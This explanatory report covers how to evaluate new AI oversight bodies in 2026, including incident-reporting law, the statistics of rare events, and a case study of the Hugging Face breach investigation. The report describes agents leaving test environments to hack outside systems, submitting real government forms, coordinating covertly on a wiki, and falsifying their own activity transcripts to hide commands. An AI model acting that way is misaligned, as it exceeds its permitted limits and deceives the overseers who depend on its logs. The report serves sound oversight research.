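# How to Judge New AI Oversight Bodies Before Their Effects Can Be Measured

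## What are the new AI oversight bodies, and what does it mean to judge one?

An AI oversight body is an organisation, outside an AI developer's product teams, that investigates, audits or tests AI systems or the companies that build them. Most are very new. The British government set up the first public institute for testing AI models in 2023. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an agreement under which each company is to work with an outside auditor. Several bills before the US Congress would create more oversight bodies.

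There are three main kinds of new AI oversight body. An incident board investigates AI failures after they happen and recommends changes, usually without power to punish. An audit body checks whether a developer does what a law, a standard or its own policy requires. An evaluation institute, often public, tests what AI models can do and how they behave. All three deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable systems at a given time. Several incidents reported in 2026 are the kind these bodies would examine. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) notes that the developer Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar testing incidents.

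Judging an oversight body means asking whether it makes the world safer, and by enough to justify its cost. The answer depends partly on what powers the body has.

### What each kind of body can compel

No board dedicated to AI incidents is operating yet in the United States, so the best example is a design for one. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations in September, as Johnson (2026) reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. It would have five members and no regulatory role. According to ExecutiveGov, it could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It would investigate major cyber incidents, near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and breakdowns in regulatory oversight, and it would run a voluntary, anonymised channel for reporting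 near misses. The board could force a company to hand over its logs but not to change anything afterwards.

A rival design came from the House of Representatives on 18 November. The ROOT CAUSE Act, from Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres, would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal civilian networks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board would have no enforcement authority, and that its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. Members would need a majority vote to open a case. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the bill calls for published selection criteria, which would let an outsider list the incidents that qualified and see which ones the board did not review. The board's location is probably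 its weak point, because its cases could include failures in CISA's own work, whereas Markey's board would be independent.

An oversight body may give up the power to punish so that companies will report incidents candidly. A candid report records what failed and what the engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that such a report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Companies that expect a lawsuit therefore have reason to write less down.

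The current example of audit bodies is the external auditors that the six companies have agreed to hire to assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two auditors could therefore apply quite different tests, so a clean report on one company would be little help in comparing it with another.

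An auditor without legal backing sees only what the audited organisation chooses to show. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes two cases from outside the frontier AI industry. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match records about the same person across databases. It could not get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead. Eticas, the auditing group behind the paper, did get access to a national child-welfare system in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children. It delivered its report in March 2020, but nobody ever released it. Outsiders had nothing to judge that audit by until an anonymised summary appeared six years later.

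The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the longest-running evaluation institute. *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, describes three methods. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick assessment. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat probe the model in depth. Human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, measure whether AI helps people such as novices or computer science students with potentially harmful tasks. In its first year, the institute evaluated 16 models by working with developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No statute backed this work, though the government had announced plans for one. Ilott and Leung also say that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute cannot publish all of its results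 because some are sensitive.

The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It too relies on partnership with developers, according to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Outsiders have trouble judging even the voluntary version because the government was keeping its rules for frontier models private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

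The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Because the AI Office is both an evaluator and an enforcer, evidence about how developers treat a voluntary institute may not apply to it.

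### Where things stood in early December 2026

The agreement of 29 September is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it, though the White House's December statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. The accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

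The Accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirement, though Trump called it morally binding. Gold and Talcott's *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (2026) raised the question of enforcement on the day of the signing. The original text also had no firm deadlines and no clear consequence for a company that fell short, as The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) noted.

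The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and the six companies received deadlines when they met with it on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are to be in place, and the board committees should also have met to review compliance. In the White House statement, which CNA (2026) quotes, the companies "committed" to the standards but "aim" for the committee meeting, so a company whose committee first meets in March would miss a target without breaking a commitment. The penalties remain as unclear as they were in September.

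The same task force has told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and it is designing a process for doing so. In October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. According to Hoefer's summary, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no one outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

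Congress may adopt a narrower definition of an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require developers to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and would let the department order a shutdown. But a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began inside a test. A body using the bill's definition could report few or no incidents in a year when a body using the October guidance recorded many.

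Some American states have moved ahead of Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, in most cases within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. Illinois has also passed a law. The different start dates may later allow comparisons between states, unless Congress removes the differences. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in third-party audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, has since outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws.

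| Body or law | Kind | Status, early December 2026 | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Evaluation institute | Running since 2023 | Built on cooperation with developers; the government has planned a statute |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Evaluation institute | Running | Built on partnership with developers |
| EU AI Office | Evaluation and enforcement | Running | Documents, access to models, fines (through the Commission) |
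| California's frontier AI law | Reporting duty | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reporting duty | Enacted, starts 1 January 2027 | Incident reports |
| External auditors under the Accord | Audit body | Agreed, due by 31 December 2026 | Whatever the company's contract allows |
| Board committees under the Accord | Company oversight | Agreed, first meeting by 31 January 2027 as an aim | Depends on each company's own rules |
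| Markey's investigations board | Incident board | Proposed | Evidence, by subpoena |
| ROOT CAUSE Act board | Incident board | Proposed | No power to enforce; the bill sets rules on access to information |
| American AI Security Act reviews | Government evaluation | Proposed | Access to models before release |

The last row refers to a bill of 10 November from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Before releasing a covered model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to it and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer could release the model.

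Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democratic sponsors will then be in the majority. The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and House Democrats have signalled that they will investigate AI firms and push new rules (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, they intend to assess the causes through their own contacts in industry and intelligence. This amounts to a very informal incident board, and it needs no new law.

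### What it means to judge one

One case can illustrate a few terms that evaluators use and ordinary speech tends to blur. In 2026 Anthropic tested a model by having it fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page would not load, the model went to the State Department's public website and submitted the real form instead. Hoefer reports that the department received 20 unfinished visa applications this way, in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

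Suppose an incident board takes up this case. It obtains the logs, finds that the test environment had an open route to the live internet, and recommends that a test stop when its practice page is missing. Anthropic then closes the route.

The board's report and recommendation are outputs, the things the body itself produces. Outputs are easy to count and can be striking. When the inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture reviewed the department's use of AI, 73 of the 82 AI uses it had identified lacked an authorisation to operate. That count doesn't measure whether any of the 73 ever harmed anyone. An outcome is the change in the world that the body exists to bring about, in this case fewer or less severe incidents of models acting on live systems. The repaired test environment lies between the two, because someone other than the board made the repair, but it is useful only if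 it prevents incidents.

The counterfactual is what would have happened if the board had not existed or had not acted. Anthropic already knew about the visa forms and had told the government, so it might well have closed the route without any board. In that case the board can claim little credit at Anthropic, even though the company did exactly what the report recommended. The board may have done more good at a second developer that had the same open route, had not yet had an accident, and learned of the danger from the published report. Suppose that models would leave their test environments six times next year without the board and four times with it. The board would then have prevented two incidents, but someone would have to estimate the six because only the four that happened would be recorded.

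A theory of change is a written, step-by-step account of how the body's work should lead to its outcome, including the assumption behind each step. The imaginary board's might be as follows.

1. The board hears of the incident. This assumes that the developer notices it and reports it. In another of Anthropic's cases a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company detected it only in late September.
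2. The board finds the true cause. This assumes that the logs survive and that the board can get them, which is the argument for subpoena power.
3. The board publishes a recommendation that would fix the cause, in enough detail for other developers to use.
4. Developers carry it out. No proposed US board could make them, so the assumption is that reputation, insurers, customers or their own concern will.
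5. The repaired environments hold. This assumes that the next, more capable model does not find another way out.

Writing the chain down shows where a body is likely to fail and what evidence would reveal the failure. It also guards against optimism, because a chain of plausible steps is less likely to hold than any one of them. For example, if each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would have about a one in three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

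A theory of change also has to stay within the body's mandate, and the evaluation institutes face a serious criticism on this point. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the public AI safety institutes founded in the past few years deal only with frontier models and the dangers those might pose, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. They say the institutes' mandates don't include monitoring systems after deployment or measuring what happens to the people those systems score. Both have a stake in the matter, since Eticas audits deployed systems, and their paper is a working draft. They also overstate the case somewhat, because the UK institute evaluates impacts on society, among other things, and regularly tests models that are already public. Still, testing a public model is a different job from monitoring a hospital's or a welfare agency's software in use, and Ilott and Leung's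 account of the institute's first year doesn't describe any such monitoring.

If the criticism is broadly right, it limits what an institute can fairly be blamed or credited for. Injustices in a welfare-scoring system are no evidence that an institute has failed at testing frontier models, and a fall in the total harm from AI would be poor evidence that it had succeeded, because much of that harm lies outside its remit. One can judge it on whether its tests are accurate and whether developers and governments act on them.

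Even when an oversight body has a well-drawn mandate, its outcomes are hard to measure for three reasons. Serious incidents are few, the harms it exists to prevent may be years away when the preventive work is done, and there are few developers to compare. The Accord covers six companies, one of which is mainly a chipmaker.

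## Why not just count incidents before and after?

Suppose serious incidents average four a year, and two occur in the year after an incident board opens. That drop would be weak evidence that the board works, even if every incident came to light and nothing else had changed.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Statisticians usually model counts like these with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ incidents a year, the chance of exactly k incidents in n years is e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!. If λ is four, about one year in four will have two or fewer incidents by chance alone.

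If incidents happen at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n years without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Five clean years rule out only rates above 0.6 a year, or one incident every 20 months. They reveal little about a catastrophe that would happen once a decade on average without oversight. Five clean years would then have a 61% chance of happening if the board did nothing and a 78% chance if it halved the risk, so a clean record is only about 1.3 times likelier with the effective board.

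Comparing two periods takes more data still, because luck affects both counts. The square-root approximation gives a quick estimate of how much more. The scatter of a Poisson count grows with its average, but the square root of the count has a variance of about 1/4 unless the average is very small. The difference between two such square roots then has a variance of about 1/2. Take a two-sided 5% test, which wrongly finds a change, up or down, 5% of the time when there is none. Ask also for 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. These choices bring in the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal curve. If the yearly rate goes from a to b, the number of years needed on each side is

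n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [2(√a − √b)²] ≈ 3.92 / (√a − √b)²

To detect a fall from four incidents a year to two, the comparison needs about 11 years of data before the board opened and 11 after. To detect a fall from one incident a decade to one in two decades, it needs about 460 years on each side. In both cases the rate halves, and the earlier period has to contain about 46 incidents. For the imaginary board in the previous section, which cut escapes from test environments from six a year to four, the comparison would need 19 years on each side.

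New AI bodies don't have 11 years of earlier records. California's reporting duty, one of the first, dates from January 2026. A long record after a body starts work can only partly make up for a short one before. In the four-to-two example, a baseline shorter than about six years is too short however long the later record grows, because the earlier rate stays too uncertain.

Real incidents probably also cluster more than the Poisson model allows, because a flaw shared by several agents or companies can cause a burst of them. If the variance of the counts is three times their average, the number of years needed triples, from 11 to about 34. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* describes how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, as a message board between 11 May and 2 July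 2026. Outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. A register could record this as one incident or as thousands.

### A better board can have worse figures

So far we have assumed that someone records every incident. In practice, recorded incidents equal true incidents multiplied by the share that people detect and report.

An oversight body is supposed to raise the share of incidents that are detected, by opening a reporting channel, asking for logs and telling engineers what to look for. Suppose true incidents fall from four a year to two while detection rises from 40% to 80%. Recorded incidents stay at 1.6 a year, so the body appears to have achieved nothing. If true incidents had fallen only to three, recorded incidents would have risen to 2.4 a year, and a body that prevented a quarter of all incidents would seem to have increased them by 50%.

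The same effect can make a bad board look good. If companies distrust it and stop reporting incidents, detection might drop to 20% while true incidents rise to six, and the recorded count would fall to 1.2. Researchers who count human rights abuses face the same problem.

In 2026 much of the detection happened outside official channels. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Changes in the law could quickly shift the share of incidents detected. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that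 could breach a third party's security. If the state agreed, developers would probably find more incidents in the first year whether or not more were happening.

A second source can help separate the number of incidents from the share that companies report. If outside researchers find ten incidents on their own, and companies had already reported four of them, the reporting share is about 40%. This works only if the researchers' chances of finding an incident don't depend on whether the company reported it. Conspicuous incidents are likely to turn up on both lists, which makes the estimate too high.

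### Growth in use and capability

AI systems are also changing while the oversight body operates. If developers run twice as many agents next year, a constant number of incidents means agents have become safer on average. The usual fix is to compare incidents per million hours of agent activity, just as safety analysts compare accidents per flight or per mile driven.

Dividing incidents by hours of agent activity corrects for volume but not for capability, which can make each hour riskier. Suppose there are four incidents in the year before a board opens. Over the next few years, the hours of agent activity triple and more capable agents double the risk in each hour, so without the board there would be 24 incidents a year. The board prevents half of them, leaving 12. The raw count has tripled, which makes the board look harmful. The rate per hour is the same as at the start, so dividing by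 hours makes the board look useless, even though it halves the number of incidents.

For a breach that began inside a test, like the one at Hugging Face, hours of testing would be a better denominator than the number of public users, but the developers hold those figures. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) similarly says that private companies hold most of the information on how models already on the market perform. An oversight body can also change the denominator. If it persuades a developer to postpone a risky series of tests, incidents and testing hours fall together, so the rate per hour does not show the benefit.

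### What the law counts

Incident counts from two years can be compared only if both include the same kinds of event. As of July 2025, there was no consensus on what an AI incident is, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). That paper's working definition includes near misses as well as events that caused real-world harm.

California's law is much narrower. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that three of its four categories of "critical safety incident" require actual physical harm. Theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. The catastrophic-risk category starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, applies only if the behaviour shows a materially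 higher catastrophic risk, which LawAI thinks a developer cannot judge with confidence. The law is narrow partly by design. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law did not cover similar cases at Anthropic and Meta either. Yet the governor's November announcement, published by Random Lengths News as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited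 weaknesses on outside platforms. An analyst who counted only the incidents reportable under the law could get a figure near zero for the same year.

GovAI's brief proposes widening the reporting rules in California, other US states and the EU to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, setting out what data developers must preserve, and piloting a safe harbour (protection from penalties for those who report early and candidly). All of these changes would tend to raise the number of recorded incidents, the wider rules by changing what counts and the others by raising the share detected. The brief also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and plans to fix failures, with follow-up, which might lower the true number. If a state adopted the whole package at once,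 the number of recorded incidents would almost certainly jump, and nobody could tell from the total whether the investigations were working.

California may soon see such a jump. An executive order of 18 September asked for proposals to update the definition to include loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the expert panel has since recommended wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. These changes seem to be improvements, but they would make earlier and later incident counts no longer comparable. The state could reduce this problem by marking whether each new report would also have met the old definition.

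### The official data so far

There is very little to count yet. Under the text of the California law on Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, beginning on 1 January 2027. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will not be able to re-sort the incidents under a different definition. A low number will also be hard to interpret, because it could reflect poor compliance rather than few incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

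The EU's duty is broader on paper, but what it covers is less certain. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) explains that the Act defines the term for AI systems and never adapted it to models. The definition covers four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so a literal reading would exclude the Hugging Face breach. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, which arguably include this one.

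The Act may also cover only models on the EU market. An OpenAI model not intended for release was the main cause of the Hugging Face breach, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. Herbosch considers Sol's involvement the more natural trigger for the report. On a strict reading of the Act, the same breach by the internal model alone might not have been reportable.

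No EU total is public, but the known OpenAI cases allow a rough check. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach. The Commission confirmed that it also received a report on DseWiki, but its spokesman declined to say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came before the researchers published. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident of May 2026, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In that incident, agents flooded a software package registry with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It therefore reported two, or possibly three, of these four incidents, all of which later became public.

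The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, not the separate reporting duty for frontier models, according to the law firm Freshfields. A future EU series that added the two sets of reports together would mix, for example, medical software failures with models breaking out of test environments.

### What counting can still do

Counting is still useful when the effect is very large or incidents are frequent. The table uses the square-root formula to show how much data is needed before and after for the same 5% test and 80% power, if detection and use stay constant.

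| True fall in incidents | Incidents expected in the earlier period | Time on each side at 4 incidents a year | Time on each side at 200 incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 373 years | 7.5 years |
| 20% | 352 | 88 years | 1.8 years |
| 50% | 46 | 11 years | 3 months |
| 90% | 8 | 2 years | 2 weeks |

The bottom row is rough because the approximation is less accurate when counts are this small. Still, if a board got every developer to close the same open route to the internet, and escapes by that route nearly stopped, a few years of data would probably show it. Even if the share of escapes detected doubled, a 90% fall in escapes would still show up as an 80% fall in recorded ones.

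The right-hand column is more promising for most bodies, but it depends on good records of minor incidents, and proposals for collecting those records conflict. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose that the government run an adverse-event reporting system for AI, like those that collect reports of harm from medicines and medical devices. They would require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leave less severe harms to voluntary reporting, because broad or vague duties can discourage reporting or overwhelm the system with poor data.

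Making reports compulsory for rare events and voluntary for more common ones is a sensible way to learn about new dangers, since a single good report can reveal one. It is less useful for measuring a body's effect, because the events that must be reported are too few to analyse, and reporting is voluntary for those that might be numerous enough. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in health care had led to missing incidents and data that could not be compared. CSET recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. LawAI proposes making near misses reportable too, and defining the main categories by observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls, so that fewer reports depend on a company's judgement of risk.

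LawAI's approach seems better for measurement, at least for events that a computer can record without anyone deciding to report them. A developer could log every blocked attempt by an agent to reach the internet from a test environment, and an audit body could check that the logging rules stay the same from year to year. There might be hundreds of these attempts, enough to detect a modest change within a year or two, though fewer attempts might not mean fewer serious incidents. The logs would need protection from the agents, since agents in the Hugging Face case faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.

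## How can we tell whether a body is doing its job?

An incident board that never obtains the logs, or an auditor whose reports nobody reads, is unlikely to prevent much harm. Outsiders can discover such failures within months, long before they could detect a change in the number of incidents. They can do this through process evaluation, a study of whether a body works as designed, whom it reaches and how those people respond. The *Magenta Book*, HM Treasury's guide to evaluation for the British government, distinguishes this from impact evaluation, which measures the difference the work made, and from value-for-money evaluation, which assesses whether that difference justified the cost.

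A process evaluation starts from the theory of change. If the evidence exists, an evaluator can check each step, such as the five for the imaginary incident board.

### Checking that an evaluation is possible

Joseph Wholey, an American evaluation specialist, found in the 1970s that many US government programmes were not ready for evaluation. Their goals were vague, or nobody had kept the data that an evaluator would need. He proposed a short preliminary study, the evaluability assessment. The assessor reads the programme's documents, interviews its managers and the people who would use the results, and looks at how the programme runs in practice. The assessor then asks four questions:

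1. Do the people in charge agree on realistic goals?
2. Do they agree on what they need to find out?
3. Can an evaluator get the data at a reasonable cost?
4. Is anyone willing and able to act on the results?

The external auditors due under the White House Accord do well on the first question because they have a clear job. They do badly on the third because outsiders may learn only that each company has an auditor. This is easy to fix before the companies sign. The contract could require the auditor to publish which controls it tested, how many of those failed, and which others it asked to test but could not.

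Missing denominators are another common problem. An incident board that completes six investigations in a year has done well if eight incidents qualified and badly if sixty did. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs a list of every qualifying incident, including those the board declined to investigate. The board has to keep that list from its first day, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

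### What to measure

Graham Moore and colleagues wrote the UK Medical Research Council's 2015 guidance on process evaluation for complex health programmes, but it fits oversight bodies well. It divides process evaluation into three parts. Implementation covers what the programme delivers, how much of it, how closely it follows the plan and whom it reaches. Mechanisms are how people respond to the programme, and context is everything outside it that helps or hinders it. These parts might become the following questions for the three kinds of AI oversight body.

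| | Incident board | Audit body | Evaluation institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | What share of qualifying incidents did it investigate? | What share of the developer's duties did it test, rather than only read about? | What share of major models did it test, and did it finish before release? |
| Access | How many days passed before it had the logs? Which records did the company refuse? | Could it choose its own samples? | Did it test the version that the developer released? |
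| Independence | Who set the dates and questions? Could the company edit the findings? | Who pays the auditor, and who can dismiss it? | Who decides which results to publish? |
| Expertise | Can its staff read agent logs without the company's help? | Do its staff understand the controls they check? | Can its staff get a model to show what it can do? |
| Reach | Did engineers at other developers read the report? | Did the company's board see the full findings? | Did the people who decide on release see the results? |
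| Response | Which recommendations did developers carry out? | Which failures had the company fixed by the next audit? | Did the developer change the model, its safeguards or the release date? |

Evaluators also need to ask about the circumstances a body worked under. A slow year may result from a surge in incidents, a lawsuit or the loss of senior staff to the companies under review, and each would call for a different remedy.

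Data on most of these measures accumulate much faster than data on serious incidents. A board that makes 40 records requests a year can tell within a year or two whether companies are refusing more of them.

An evaluator should not mark down every departure from the plan. The Medical Research Council's guidance treats adaptation as part of implementation, because staff who change a plan may be improving it. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a good example.

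### The Hugging Face investigation

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI later let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The investigators had no legal powers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods in unusual detail, enough to answer most of the questions for an incident board.

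OpenAI set the dates under review, 26 June to 13 July. It also agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. OpenAI requested one of the questions, which was whether the benchmark itself had contributed. This was worth asking, even though it could have drawn attention away from the model. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the investigators found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

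Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Under the agreed scope, the investigators did not review either episode or assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

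The investigation can be judged against METR's earlier description of what a full one would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the root causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. The agreement with OpenAI excluded these questions. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined in, but the investigators could not pursue it. They therefore explain the immediate causes well but leave the origin of the behaviour open.

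The investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

| Visit | What the investigators could see | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more; the full contents of the agents' message board arrived late on the last day | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
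| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time and computing capacity | How the agents organised their messages; that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, overlapping with the earlier ones | How the agents' large joint projects developed; that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

The most important change was in how OpenAI selected the transcripts. It had assembled the early ones by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested their coverage by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI searched further and found six, and its own larger check put the coverage of agent activity at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI provided every ExploitGym transcript from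 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address. The investigators repeated the test on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts and traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent. If only 95% of the board's messages had been traceable, a result that good would have come up about 4% of the time.

If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published report would have relied on a small, unrepresentative sample and missed the falsified records. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and the investigators found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases they found were small tests. An evaluator who scored the review on whether it kept to its timetable would have marked it down for the extension, the change that did most to improve it.

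OpenAI had some control over what the investigators published. It could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. It sent comments or redactions four times. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions without the report disclosing it, and they stated that it had not. This safeguard is useful but weaker than publishing without the company's edits.

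METR took no payment from OpenAI, apart from free use of its models worth about $400,000, but it faced another kind of pressure. The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. A board with subpoena power would have less reason to worry about this because it would depend less on companies' invitations.

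A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. The criticism seems fair on editing and scope but weaker on data, because the investigators eventually saw nearly all the relevant transcripts. However, they got that access because OpenAI chose to invite them back, and another company might not.

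Expertise was another limit. The three investigators could not read all of the more than one thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data in an early chart. Another described an agent's disguised attempt to insert malicious code without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. An incident board will face the same problem whenever it depends on a company's own model to read that company's logs.

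Judged by the questions in the table, the investigation did well on speed and, eventually, on access. It was weaker on scope and control over the text. It cannot be scored on response, because OpenAI's fixes were outside its remit and the investigators did not assess them.

### New York's audits of hiring software

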